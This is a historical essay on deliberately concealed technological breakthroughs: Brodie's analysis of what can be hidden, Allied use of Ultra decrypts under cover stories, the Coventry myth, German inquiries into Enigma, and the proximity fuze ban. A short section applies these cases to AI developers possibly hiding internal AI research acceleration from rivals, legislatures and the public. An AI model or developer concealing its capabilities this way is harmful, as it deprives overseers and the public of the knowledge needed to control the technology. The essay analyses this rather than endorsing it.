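# Historical cases of concealed technological breakthroughs and what they suggest about secret AI acceleration

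## What is a concealed breakthrough, and what exactly can be hidden?

A concealed breakthrough is a major technical advance that its holder deliberately keeps secret from rivals or the public. Governments have hidden weapons, codebreaking and whole laboratories, and firms have hidden manufacturing processes. Many famous surprises don't qualify because nobody deliberately hid the technology. The needle-gun, a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could fire quickly while lying down, was not a secret when Prussia defeated Austria at Sadowa in 1866, though it is usually credited with the victory. *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an early Cold War paper by the American strategist Bernard Brodie, points out that the Prussians had adopted the gun by 1851 and had fought with it in 1864 as Austria's allies. The Austrians had seen it and had failed to copy it.

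Military secrecy about technology is also fairly recent. Brodie found that nineteenth-century governments hid their troop movements but hardly bothered to hide their weapons. The London weekly *Engineering* printed cross-sections of new naval guns and reported how well they performed against armor. Krupp, the German steelmaker, invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to watch its guns at the German government's own testing ground. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, opposed buying submarines partly because Britain and France were richer and could pay for the experiments, and the results would reach everyone anyway. Governments became more secretive around the turn of the century, and by 1914 strict secrecy about new weapons was universal. Brodie thought they had given little thought to either policy. Firms had guarded trade secrets all along, keeping commercially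 valuable information confidential instead of patenting it.

### Five things a holder can hide

A holder can hide that an effort exists, that its goal is feasible, what method it uses, how far it has progressed, and that the advance is in use. One of these can leak while the others stay secret, so "the secret got out" is usually too vague to draw conclusions from.

The existence of even an enormous effort can stay hidden. About 130,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb program at its peak, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, and the program's plant and payroll rivaled those of the American car industry. News of the program astounded the American public in 1945.

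Feasibility is the fact that something can be done, as distinct from the method of doing it. Brodie called the atomic bomb's existence the most important single secret about it, and the United States revealed that secret by using the bomb. A rival who has seen a technology work no longer has to wonder whether they are spending money on something impossible.

The method can stay secret for years after that kind of exposure. The French 75 mm field gun was famous, but France kept its recoil mechanism, designed in 1898, to itself throughout the First World War. Brodie distinguished sharply between knowing that a weapon exists and knowing how to make it. Once rivals know roughly what a weapon does, they will learn little more of value unless they get blueprints, detailed photographs, accounts of research problems and how the engineers solved them, descriptions of the production process, or the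 weapon itself.

How far the work has got is a separate matter again. After 1945 everyone knew that the United States had atomic bombs, but it still hid how many it had, how fast it was making them and how well the later models performed. (Brodie suspected that enough came out through ordinary democratic politics to give the Soviets some good guesses.)

Finally, a holder may hide that the advance is in use. The proximity fuze sets off a shell when it comes near its target, so the shell doesn't need to hit directly. American warships fired large numbers of these shells for over a year without many of the navy's own officers knowing about them. Enemy airmen who survived had no particular reason to suspect anything except very accurate fuze-setting. Codebreaking depends almost entirely on this kind of secrecy, because an enemy who learns that someone is reading his messages will change the code.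 People who act on decoded messages therefore often need a cover story, a false but plausible explanation of how they learned something or why they succeeded.

Keeping the five apart helps with at least one old argument. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, writes that France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in the utmost secrecy in the 1860s, and that as a result the army never worked out how best to use it before the war of 1870. Brodie had already attacked an earlier version of this story. He noted that the design was Belgian and that staff officers from several armies, including the Prussian, had inspected the gun in Brussels. By his account, France tried from 1869 to hide that it was building the gun in substantial numbers. If he is right, only the scale of adoption was secret, which makes the mitrailleuse a poor example of a hidden invention. Mahnken's point about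 training could still hold, because troops cannot drill freely with guns that their army will not admit to having.

### Hidden from whom?

A secret can be kept from one audience after another has learned it. The Soviet government learned of the atomic bomb through its own channels before Hiroshima, while the American public learned of it from President Truman's announcement of the raid. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried ballistic missiles, and a spy ring around John Walker, an insider in the US Navy, sold that fact to Moscow. (An insider is a person with authorized knowledge of a concealed program; a defector is an insider who leaves for another country and tells what he knows.) In the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long, a political scientist then working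 for the American Joint Staff, remarked that the general public still did not know about the tracking when Moscow did. Holders of a secret often do not know who else has learned it, and in this case the US government did not realize at once that Moscow knew.

Officials sometimes keep a secret even when they know the enemy already has it. During the Second World War, American officers could not mention radar in public long after their superiors had learned that the enemy was using it too. Navy security officials let Brodie refer to radar in a 1943 printing of one of his books, then made him remove the references from a later printing. He complained, fairly it seems, that such rules made legitimate security look ridiculous.

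Hiding a capability from allies makes it harder to plan together. France refused to share its recoil mechanism even with the countries fighting beside it. Long said that in a modern coalition, a few trusted members may have to do the planning and hand finished plans to the rest. The same problem arises within a single government. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified American war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programs. The organizers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work, and one wargamer called the result "magic pixie dust".

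Legislatures and the public have a different claim to know about a breakthrough, since they are supposed to control its holder. Senator Brien McMahon argued that secrecy about the rate of atomic bomb production left Congress and the public unable to judge American military policy. Brodie granted that there was important truth in this, but replied that neither had the strategic knowledge needed to interpret the production figures. This defense of secrecy is a little circular, because a legislature that never sees the figures has little reason to acquire that knowledge.

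A firm normally cares most about hiding a breakthrough from its competitors. Customers can use a product every day without learning how the factory makes it.

### What exposure costs the holder

Exposure lets a rival, in Mahnken's words, "copy or counter" the advance. The rival can build the same thing or adopt a countermeasure, which is a change that reduces the advance's value, such as a new cipher or a quieter submarine.

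Which of these is the greater danger depends on the advance. Some weapons are simple and work mainly by surprise. In the First World War, chlorine gas came from containers almost identical to ones that industry had long used. It was extremely effective at first, but armies quickly countered it. Brodie argued that secrecy about such a weapon serves to lengthen the time between its first use and the enemy's remedy. A better bomber or tank takes years of engineering, and rivals cannot easily copy or counter it even when they know its performance. In his account, secrecy about this kind of weapon has four purposes: to avoid prompting a rival to start a similar project, to avoid making that project easier, to hide the tactical ideas behind the weapon, and to preserve some surprise. Mere news that the weapon exists, with a rough description, undermines all of these except the second, because the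 rival still has to do the engineering.

Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military capabilities that lose much of their effect if the adversary knows of them. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a technique for disabling enemy missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working altogether, because the enemy can fix the flaw. This loss can be sudden and total, and a lead in engineering will not prevent it.

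Copying also hurts some holders more than others. In 1805 the British admiral Lord St Vincent called the prime minister, William Pitt, the greatest fool that ever existed for encouraging Robert Fulton's experiments with submarines. Britain already commanded the seas, and a weapon that let weaker navies sink battleships would threaten that command even if Britain invented it first.

### What concealment costs the holder

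Even successful concealment has drawbacks, the best known being that a capability cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. George Keyworth, science adviser to President Reagan, said "There's no deterrence in a black program", black being the Pentagon's word for secret. Mahnken warns that rivals who underestimate the holder may even grow bold enough to attack. Telling them about the capability does not solve the problem, because they may not believe it, and a demonstration that convinces them may also show them which of their own weaknesses to fix. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, treat this as a trade-off between political gain and effectiveness in war.

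Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the work or building on it. Scientists after 1945 often said that secrecy strangles science. Brodie found the claim doctrinaire and pointed to the Manhattan Project, which did important science in secret. That example shows that secrecy need not paralyze research, but it favors his case, because a project that large could bring in much of the relevant expertise. Brodie's own example of asdic, the British device for detecting submarines by sound, is a better one against secrecy. Asdic was secret enough to prevent any general discussion of its limits, and the British relied on it too heavily and neglected to build destroyers and convoy escorts. Brodie also observed that the obligation to keep secrets deters many skilled people from taking the job.

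Secrecy hurts a weapon's users as well as its critics. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, adds that a weapon is likely to disappoint in battle if its operators have never practiced with it under realistic conditions.

### Tacit knowledge, rediscovery and the secrets that never came out

How long a secret lasts depends partly on factors outside security officers' control, such as tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and do not fully write down. Documents alone cannot transfer it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of the bomb's spread and the recollections of its designers that such skill is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They argued that if a generation of designers retired without successors, anyone starting again would partly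 have to reinvent the weapon.

Independent rediscovery happens when people who did not know of the first discovery make the same advance, and guards and oaths cannot prevent it. After World War II, nuclear scientists said there was "no secret" about the atomic bomb because the Soviets would solve the problems themselves sooner or later. Brodie answered that how soon they did so could matter a great deal in politics.

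Anyone who generalizes from known cases of concealment risks selection bias, because the secrets that were never exposed may differ from them. Mahnken recounts that TACIT BLUE, an experimental American stealth aircraft, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, but the government did not acknowledge the program until 1996. A historian listing secret aircraft from official disclosures in 1995 would have left it out.

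### Artificial intelligence and the historical cases

AI research acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI research caused by AI systems doing part of the research. It would come first from internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, gives reasons a developer might keep its best systems to itself. Researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff, and a system that multiplies their work could be worth more used internally than sold. Competitors who can buy access to the system can use it to catch up, and those who learn how far ahead the leader is may race harder. A competitor who stole the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would have the model itself. The study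 quotes a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose advantage depended on very few people having it. These are arguments about incentives, and the study offers little direct evidence, such as OpenAI's internal use of its model GPT-4 for six months before release. Leading companies talk openly about handing research to AI, so they could hardly hide the effort, but they might hide how far it has progressed and how heavily they rely on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could use to track such things.

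The historical cases are these:

- Allied codebreaking in the Second World War, whose users had to act on what they read without letting the enemy guess the source.
- The proximity fuze, which the United States for a time allowed only its ships at sea to fire, for fear of losing an intact one to the enemy.
- The atomic bomb before 1945, which stayed secret from most Americans and not from Moscow.
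- The Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the US government published within days of Hiroshima.
- Public-key cryptography, which mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found in secret and American academics then found again in the open.
- Stealth aircraft, whose existence the United States eventually let the Soviets see while it hid how they worked.
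- The Soviet biological weapons program, which broke a treaty that Moscow had signed.
- Trade secrets in industry, along with secrecy orders, by which a government forbids an inventor to publish or patent an invention for reasons of national security.

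## How did the Allies use broken codes without revealing that they had broken them?

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers broken in the Second World War. Most of it came from German messages enciphered on the electromechanical Enigma machine. The codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London, for the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of GCHQ. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma around 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France shortly before the war. Magic was the American name for decrypts of Japanese diplomatic traffic. It did not include the Japanese navy's operational codes, which were separate and which American naval codebreakers read well enough to help set an ambush for the Japanese fleet at Midway in June 1942. Japan could have changed its naval codes without changing its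 diplomatic cipher, though popular accounts often confuse the two.

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley during the war and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), he put Bletchley's staff at about 7,000 by early 1944 and its output at up to 90,000 German decrypts a month. The decrypts were useful only when commanders acted on them, and the enemy could see those actions. If bombers found enough supply ships at the right hour, someone in Berlin or Rome would eventually ask how the Allies knew where to look.

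### The rules for using a decrypt

By 1943 the British had a written set of rules, which the U.S. War Department (1943) accepted when the two countries agreed to divide the work. The first rules limited who could see Ultra. In the field, this was normally only the commanders of armies and air forces, their personal representatives, and their senior intelligence and operations officers. They had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. According to the history site Ghost Bombers, Churchill had asked in the autumn of 1940 who was seeing the decrypts and demanded large cuts to the "vast congregation" on the lists.

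The messages also travelled separately from ordinary army signals. Special Liaison Units, small detachments controlled by London, received them in their own ciphers and delivered them to the headquarters they served. American commands also had a resident Ultra officer, who explained the material and tried to stop the general from misusing it. A US Army study from after the German surrender, now in the NSA's records, collects these officers' experiences. Most of the 28 officers were lawyers in civilian life, and only two were regular soldiers. They valued their independence from the local command because part of their job was telling senior officers what they could not do. According to the study, even with daily reminders, any commander would find the temptation to use Ultra improperly "well-nigh irresistible at times".

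A commander acting on Ultra intelligence had to write orders that did not reveal the source. His instructions to subordinates could not include the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed, because the Germans might capture or intercept those instructions. Officers briefing pilots could give them only details that might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance. Nobody could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, until air or ground reconnaissance had also gone to look for it.

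Getting this second source did not have to take long. One morning a decrypt showed a large number of German motor vehicles gathered in woods near Marburg. The American air command ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods, the pilot reported what he saw, and a squadron of fighter-bombers already nearby attacked. By evening the airmen claimed to have hit more than 400 vehicles. In March 1945 another decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The Allies had known about both factories but had not realized they mattered, so a raid on just those two might have looked odd. The Americans destroyed them within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

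Ultra officers found that the decrypts were more often useful for a routine task, deciding which reports from prisoners, agents and photographs to believe. In Normandy, for example, a captured German pilot said that his unit flew from near a town called Essay. Officers who did not know about Ultra had never heard of an airfield there and proposed to bomb one at Lessay. The Ultra officer remembered decrypts that placed German fighters at Essay and showed that the Lessay airfield had been ploughed up. He could not reveal what he knew, but he could advise against the raid and have someone photograph the area the pilot had described. The photographs showed three airfields, one of which had never appeared in Ultra, and Allied aircraft attacked all three the next day. Anyone who investigated the attack would have found the prisoner's statement and the photographs, both of which were genuine.

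Where no second source existed, the British sometimes invented one. Boniface, an early cover name for the decrypts, suggested that they came from a spy. When Britain began sending Moscow summaries of German plans in the summer of 1941, its officers said the information came from high-ranking Germans who were passing it out through Switzerland. Hinsley explained that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers and might have learned the true source. The story can't have fooled Moscow for the whole war. Around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley, who did not know that Moscow was already getting the summaries, was handing over the decrypts themselves. The British did not know about him and kept up the cover story.

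The precautions slowed the work down and caused bad feeling. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads, a very secure but laborious cipher. A station using cipher machines could handle at least three times as many messages with the same staff. According to the army study, the original reason for this rule was the danger that the enemy would overrun a headquarters in the desert, and that danger had largely passed by 1944. Staff officers who were not in on the secret resented colleagues who had a guarded van and a vague title such as "Russian Liaison". Some commands had also chosen who received the material by job title, which left out men who could have made better use of it.

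### The convoys to North Africa

The fullest example is the campaign against the ships supplying the German general Erwin Rommel's desert army. Bletchley broke the Italian machine cipher used for this shipping at the end of June 1941. Hinsley traced the results in an earlier lecture, also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Decrypts of this cipher rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942.

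The staff in Cairo would look at the ships due to sail, perhaps seventeen in a day, and decide which to sink first. For each one, they sent an aircraft or submarine to a place where it would come across the ship, apparently by chance. The crew signalled the sighting, the Germans and Italians intercepted the signal, and only then could the attack go ahead. Hinsley said that the Axis commands came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. He gave those numbers in an informal talk fifty years later and may have exaggerated them, but the procedure closely matches the written rules.

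The Allies concealed their codebreaking well enough to use it to deprive Rommel's army of supplies at critical moments. In the second half of August 1942, the British sank 33 percent of the cargo sent to him and 41 percent of the fuel. In October they sank 45 percent of the cargo.

But the Axis could respond to the losses without knowing their cause. In late 1941 Germany strengthened its air force in the Mediterranean and moved 21 U-boats there, a third of its operational fleet. By the end of the year these reinforcements had neutralized Malta, the base for the attacks, and the shipping decrypts were of little use until the British built Malta up again. Even when a cover story protects a source, the enemy may still find a way to counter the operations that rely on it.

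In the Atlantic the British had a different problem. At first they used Ultra to steer convoys away from U-boats, and a reconnaissance flight could not explain why a convoy failed to appear. The German navy had more U-boats at sea but was finding fewer ships. The British therefore spread a false story about a radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. They let captured U-boat men write home about it, and they told their own airmen to talk about it if the Germans interrogated them.

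### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers killed 507 civilians in Coventry. Gilbert (2008), a Churchill biographer who studied the raid's records, counts 300 bombers, while Coventry City Council says nearly 500. F. W. Winterbotham, the intelligence officer who had set up the liaison units, claimed in his 1974 memoir *The Ultra Secret* that a decrypt had named the city at 3 p.m. that day. According to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, he said he had telephoned the news to one of the prime minister's private secretaries, but he wrote the book entirely from memory. His account gave rise to the story that Churchill let the city burn to protect Ultra.

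The documents contradict it. According to an Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"*, on 11 November the British had a report of a prisoner who had told his roommate that Coventry and Birmingham would suffer a colossal raid. They also knew that the Germans were planning a gigantic operation called Moonlight Sonata, and a day later they knew that it had three alternative target areas. Gilbert found that air intelligence thought these were in or around London and considered the prisoner's story doubtful. Churchill set off for the country on the afternoon of the 14th, but read the latest intelligence in his car and turned back because he expected an attack on London. He spent much of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

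No new Enigma decrypts came out between the early hours of 13 November and the early hours of the 15th, so Winterbotham had nothing to telephone. But a decrypt from around 11 November contained navigation-beam settings for Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry, without dates, so Gilbert goes slightly too far when he writes that the decrypts gave no clue to the destination. Nobody connected the settings with the big raid in time, which was a forgivable failure of analysis.

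The British learned the target a few hours ahead from the German radio beams. Ghost Bombers reports that by 3 p.m. on the 14th they had established that the beams crossed over Coventry. At 4:15 they ordered the countermeasures, including jamming, night fighters and attacks on the German airfields. About a hundred fighters flew that night and did little good. John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, wrote in an account published by the International Churchill Society that "no dilemma arose", and he seems to be right.

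### Why German investigators kept trusting Enigma

The Germans had good evidence almost from the start of the war that Enigma had been broken. Joseph Meyer reconstructs what they knew in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret NSA article. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found decrypts of their own messages in captured papers, and Polish prisoners told them that a bureau in Warsaw had been reading Enigma messages. The Germans had therefore learned that breaking Enigma was feasible, but not the method. The officers they questioned were too senior to know the details, and they never identified and questioned the young mathematicians who did.

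The Germans responded to the discovery in 1940 by dropping a weak procedure for announcing each message's settings and increasing the number of plugboard connections from six pairs to ten. They worked out that the old procedure had been open to attack in some cases, but that the attacker would have needed a special machine or a very long operation with punched-card equipment. They doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. A prisoner in North Africa later mentioned that the British and Americans had a large "park" of punched-card machines, presumably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up.

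The evidence that Enigma had been broken grew stronger in 1943. During one stretch of August, Allied forces turned up at every place where U-boats had arranged to meet at sea. The same month, a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were currently reading the orders to U-boats. Naval investigators left the possibility open but preferred to blame radar and treason. They eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read the U-boat cipher for a short time that year, but they attributed this to captured or betrayed keys. So it is a little misleading to say that the inquiries cleared Enigma, since they cleared the machine but still suspected the people around it.

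Several things led the investigators to that conclusion. They depended on cipher specialists, and at least one senior specialist, Wilhelm Fenner of the armed forces' cipher bureau, had helped to develop the machine. Fenner never saw the Polish documents because he was on bad terms with the army officer who held them. Meyer suspects that the experts also disliked the idea that a few Polish students had done what they could not. For any single loss there was usually another explanation, sometimes one that the British had supplied. According to Hinsley, when the cipher specialists reported that the Enigma could not be the cause, somebody answered that it must be radar.

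The Allies made the same mistake and were slow to notice that two of their own ciphers had been broken. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which greatly helped Rommel, and for a long period up to the end of 1942 they also read a British naval cipher for convoys.

Hinsley said that the Germans never really realized Enigma was unsafe. Meyer's evidence suggests that they came much closer to discovering the Allies' secret. By 1944 the Germans had forbidden users to send secret information or operational orders over Enigma, and they acted as if they knew that someone was reading it. Because they believed they were being betrayed, they spread their traffic over more keys so that a single traitor could expose less, which also made Bletchley's work harder. In Meyer's view, the Allied success was precarious for five and a half years.

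### When was a decrypt worth using?

In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched from a three-wheel Enigma to a four-wheel one, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. The Allies lost this access even though the German navy had not proved that anyone was reading the old version. The navy made the change as part of a general effort to improve its security.

Shipping losses give some idea of how much reading naval Enigma helped the Allies. In the four months to the end of June 1941, when Bletchley was only beginning to read it, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December, when Bletchley was reading it with little delay, they sank 120,000 tons a month, a difference of just under a million tons over the six months. Hinsley cites a calculation that allows for the growing number of U-boats and puts the reduction at about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.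 Losses on the convoy routes rose steeply in the autumn of 1942, when the U-boats returned there using a cipher Bletchley could not yet read, and fell again once Bletchley had broken it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of codebreaking, because for much of the blackout the U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where conditions differed in many ways besides the cipher. How useful the decrypts were also depended on what the Allies could do with them. In March 1943 Bletchley was reading the traffic again, but there were now too many U-boats to steer around, and losses came close to a level that would have cut Britain's supply line if it had lasted.

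These figures are good enough for an illustration of the choice that commanders faced. Let G be the gain from using a decrypt once, p the added chance that this use exposes the source, and V the value of all future access. Acting pays when

G > p × V

Suppose access saves 250,000 tons of shipping a month (one and a half million tons over six months) and exposure would shut it off for ten months, as in 1942. Then V is 2.5 million tons. Suppose also that a decrypt gives the position of a U-boat that would otherwise sink five average ships, about 21,500 tons. Attacking it is worth the risk only if the chance of exposure is below 0.9 percent, or about 1 in 116.

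This shows why cover was worth the trouble. If an undisguised attack carries a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 50,000 tons and the commander should leave the U-boat alone. If a search aircraft first "finds" the U-boat, the risk might drop to 0.2 percent, which reduces the expected loss to 5,000 tons. Even if the U-boat escapes half the time during the search, the expected gain is still 10,750 tons. These risks are invented, since nobody at the time could have measured them, but the cover flight would have been worthwhile over a wide range of assumed risks.

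The formula favours waiting less often than it seems to, because V consists of future uses. If every later opportunity had the same gain and the same risk as this one, the source would survive 1/p uses on average, so V could never be more than G/p, and waiting would never be better than acting. A commander should wait only if he or somebody else will have better or safer opportunities later. Other commanders' opportunities mattered a great deal. The British rules warned that a leak on one front would affect operations on all of them, while the general who took the risk got all of the local benefit. Left to himself, he would have acted too often, which is a good argument for posting an officer in his headquarters who did not answer to him. The rules also said that a momentary tactical advantage was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk of compromising the source", which, read literally,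 would have ruled out nearly everything the Allies did with Ultra.

The Americans took a much bolder gamble in the Pacific. In April 1943 naval codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, for a tour of bases in the Solomon Islands. On 18 April American fighters flew hundreds of miles to Bougainville and shot down his aircraft. The interception was hard to pass off as luck, so the Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden in the islands, had seen him set out. Although the Japanese did not conclude that the Americans had broken their naval code, that doesn't show the risk was sensible. Yamamoto was a valuable target, but the same codes were helping the Americans throughout the Pacific, and they could reasonably have decided either way.

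Commanders could not control the most dangerous disclosures. On 7 June 1942, just after Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, and gave details of the Japanese fleet. The article did not mention codebreaking, but a careful reader in Tokyo could have guessed it. The government took the case to a grand jury, but the navy would not explain the damage in court because that would have confirmed the secret. The jury declined to indict. Japanese intelligence probably never noticed the story.

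Magic was nearly exposed during the presidential election of 1944. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, had learned that the government was reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and he could have used this against President Roosevelt. Restricting the list of authorized recipients could not have prevented this problem. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote to Dewey privately in September, but Dewey stopped reading the letter when he saw that Marshall wanted a promise of silence. In a second letter, Marshall explained that the Japanese were still using the codes, and that their Berlin ambassador's messages were now the main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. Dewey then kept the secret through the rest of the campaign, and he lost the election.

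### How much did Ultra shorten the war?

In his 1993 talk, Hinsley estimated that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe, the Atlantic and the Mediterranean by at least two years and probably by four. He dismissed the claim that it won the war. He thought Germany was going to lose anyway once the Soviet Union had survived the German invasion and the United States had entered the war. Britain got little benefit from Ultra before the spring of 1941, and he found no substance in stories that it had helped in the Battle of Britain.

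Hinsley believed that only Ultra kept Rommel from reaching Cairo in the summer of 1942, and the British commander Claude Auchinleck had said much the same at the time. Hinsley argued that losing Egypt would also have meant losing Malta, and would have delayed the Allied conquest of North Africa from May 1943 to the summer of 1944 at the earliest, making an invasion of France impossible that year.

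The Allies might instead have given up on the Mediterranean and gone straight for France. That would have required control of the Atlantic, and Ultra had been the main reason for the first defeat of the U-boats in 1941 and an important one for the second in 1943. Hinsley thought that shipbuilding would have beaten the U-boats eventually, but too late for a landing in 1944. By 1945 Germany would have finished its coastal defenses and been bombarding Britain with V-weapons on a large scale. He therefore put the landing in 1946 at the earliest. The Allies actually took eleven months to get from Normandy to the German surrender, so at the same pace the war in Europe would have ended in 1947, two years later than it did. The higher figures assume slower fighting against a better-prepared army.

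Someone in the audience asked about the atomic bomb, which is the hardest objection to answer. The United States had a working bomb in July 1945, so the war could have lasted until 1947 or 1949 only if the Americans had not used it on Germany. Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take such things into account, then admitted that the chance of its use on Germany would have been "quite high". If so, the war without Ultra would not have lasted for most of those extra years, but Ultra would hardly be less important if the alternative was a nuclear attack on Germany.

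Another difficulty is that, as Hinsley said in the 1992 lecture, nobody could know whether the Soviets would have beaten Germany by themselves in the meantime. He also said the Allies might have taken ships and landing craft from the Pacific. People who lose one advantage usually look for another, and an estimate built on a long chain of delays makes little allowance for that. In 1943 the Allies also had long-range aircraft, better radar and new escort groups, so Ultra was not the only cause of their victory over the U-boats.

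Some of the talk's details were wrong too. Hinsley said that Bletchley caught every German spy who came to Britain by reading the Enigma traffic of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, but according to *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, the spies began arriving in September 1940 and Bletchley did not read that traffic until December 1941. In conversation he was apparently more cautious about how much codebreaking had shortened the war. The British Academy's memoir, *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, gives his personal view as perhaps two years and certainly one. One year is much easier to defend than four, because it depends only on the shipping losses and the threat to Egypt, both of which Hinsley could document.

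### The silence after 1945

Britain kept Ultra secret for almost thirty years after the war. The usual explanation is that other governments still used similar cipher machines and British codebreakers wanted to keep reading their messages. The journalist Malcolm Muggeridge revealed part of the story in his memoirs in 1973, but most English-speaking readers learned of it from Winterbotham's book the next year. Thousands of people had kept silent until then, and some of them were angry. A contributor to the blog Macfilos (2021) recalls that his father, who had served with the liaison units, was one of them.

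Hinsley pointed out that historians in those decades described events that Ultra had shaped, but either did not know about Ultra or were not free to mention it. They could therefore describe a battle accurately and still give the wrong explanation for it. Even after 1974, nobody could properly check Winterbotham's account until the government began releasing the decrypts in 1977, so the Coventry story had time to take hold.

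The silence distorted the history of computing as well. British engineers built Colossus to attack the German teleprinter ciphers, which were harder than Enigma and carried the high command's messages. Hinsley called it the first operational electronic computer, though some historians would argue with the word "computer" because it was a special-purpose machine. It was running in 1944, two years before the American army showed ENIAC to the press, but for a generation textbooks gave ENIAC the credit. Colossus was still secret when an American court examined who had invented the electronic computer, in a patent case that ended in 1973. Some of the knowledge survived. Max Newman, who had led the Bletchley section that used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory at Manchester after the war. He knew from experience that large electronic machines could work, but he could not tell his new colleagues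 how he knew.

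## Why were some secret weapons held back from use?

Both sides in the Second World War kept some of their best inventions out of battles where they would have saved lives at once, because using a weapon could put it in enemy hands. Some shells fail to explode, for example, so the enemy could pick up a new one and take it apart. Ultra decrypts did not carry this risk, since commanders could use them without the enemy ever seeing them.

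### How the proximity fuze worked

Anti-aircraft shells rarely hit an aircraft directly, so gunners tried to burst them close enough for the fragments to hit it. An ordinary time fuze burst the shell a set number of seconds after firing, and the setting depended on an estimate of where the aircraft would be by then. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) gives the burst range of a five-inch naval shell as about 70 yards. A shell travelling at 500 yards a second covers that distance in a seventh of a second, so a small error in the setting wasted the shell. Ships compensated by firing large numbers of shells, which worked badly when aircraft attacked from several directions.

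The proximity fuze made the estimate unnecessary. It contained a small radio that transmitted as the shell flew. A nearby aircraft reflected some of the waves, and the reflections combined with the fuze's own signal. The combined signal grew stronger as the shell got closer, until it tripped an electronic switch that discharged a capacitor and set off the shell.

The theory was simple, but the radio had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle, withstand an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity and spin about 500 times a second. Firing the gun often broke ordinary dry batteries. American engineers designed a battery that used the shock to break a glass ampule of liquid. The spin of the shell then forced the liquid between the battery's plates and started the current.

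In August 1942 the new cruiser *Cleveland* tested the proximity fuze on three radio-controlled aircraft and destroyed them all with four shells. Howeth was aboard and saw it. The fuze had its first success in combat on 5 January 1943, when the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber in the Pacific with its second salvo. During 1943 the navy fired about 9,100 five-inch anti-aircraft shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with time fuzes, and credited the proximity fuzes with 51 percent of the hits. By those figures, shells with proximity fuzes were about three times as effective, and the naval reference site NavWeaps puts the advantage at three to four times.

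### Keeping the fuze over water

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American high command, banned the fuze from any place where the enemy might recover a shell. This limited it to fighting at sea and kept ships from using it to bombard enemy coasts. (NavWeaps says that two American destroyers fired some at Tarawa in November 1943, which seems to conflict with the ban.) According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, was among the generals who had advised against developing the fuze at all, because they feared that the enemy would copy or jam it.

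The proximity fuze may have been easier to jam than military leaders knew. According to the hobby site WW2DB, Winfield Salisbury, a specialist at Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, built a jammer in two weeks that set off the fuzes about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, reportedly kept this even more secret than the fuze itself because he thought the military would refuse to use a fuze so easy to defeat. If the story is true, he kept one of the best arguments for the ban from the people who had to decide on it.

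Copying of the proximity fuze was a greater danger to the Allies than to Germany, because an anti-aircraft weapon is more useful to the side that faces more enemy aircraft. By 1943 American bombers were flying over Germany in large daylight formations, while the Luftwaffe had few bombers left to attack Britain. General Earle Partridge, who had commanded an American bomber division in Europe, said in a 1969 interview quoted by Flight Journal that German guns with proximity fuzes "would have given our formation a drubbing from the ground".

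The ban kept the armies fighting in Italy from using the fuzes, even though factories had delivered almost two million by the end of 1943, vastly more than the navy's guns were firing at aircraft. Some of the stored fuzes would not have suited an army howitzer, but a general shortage was not the reason the armies went without them.

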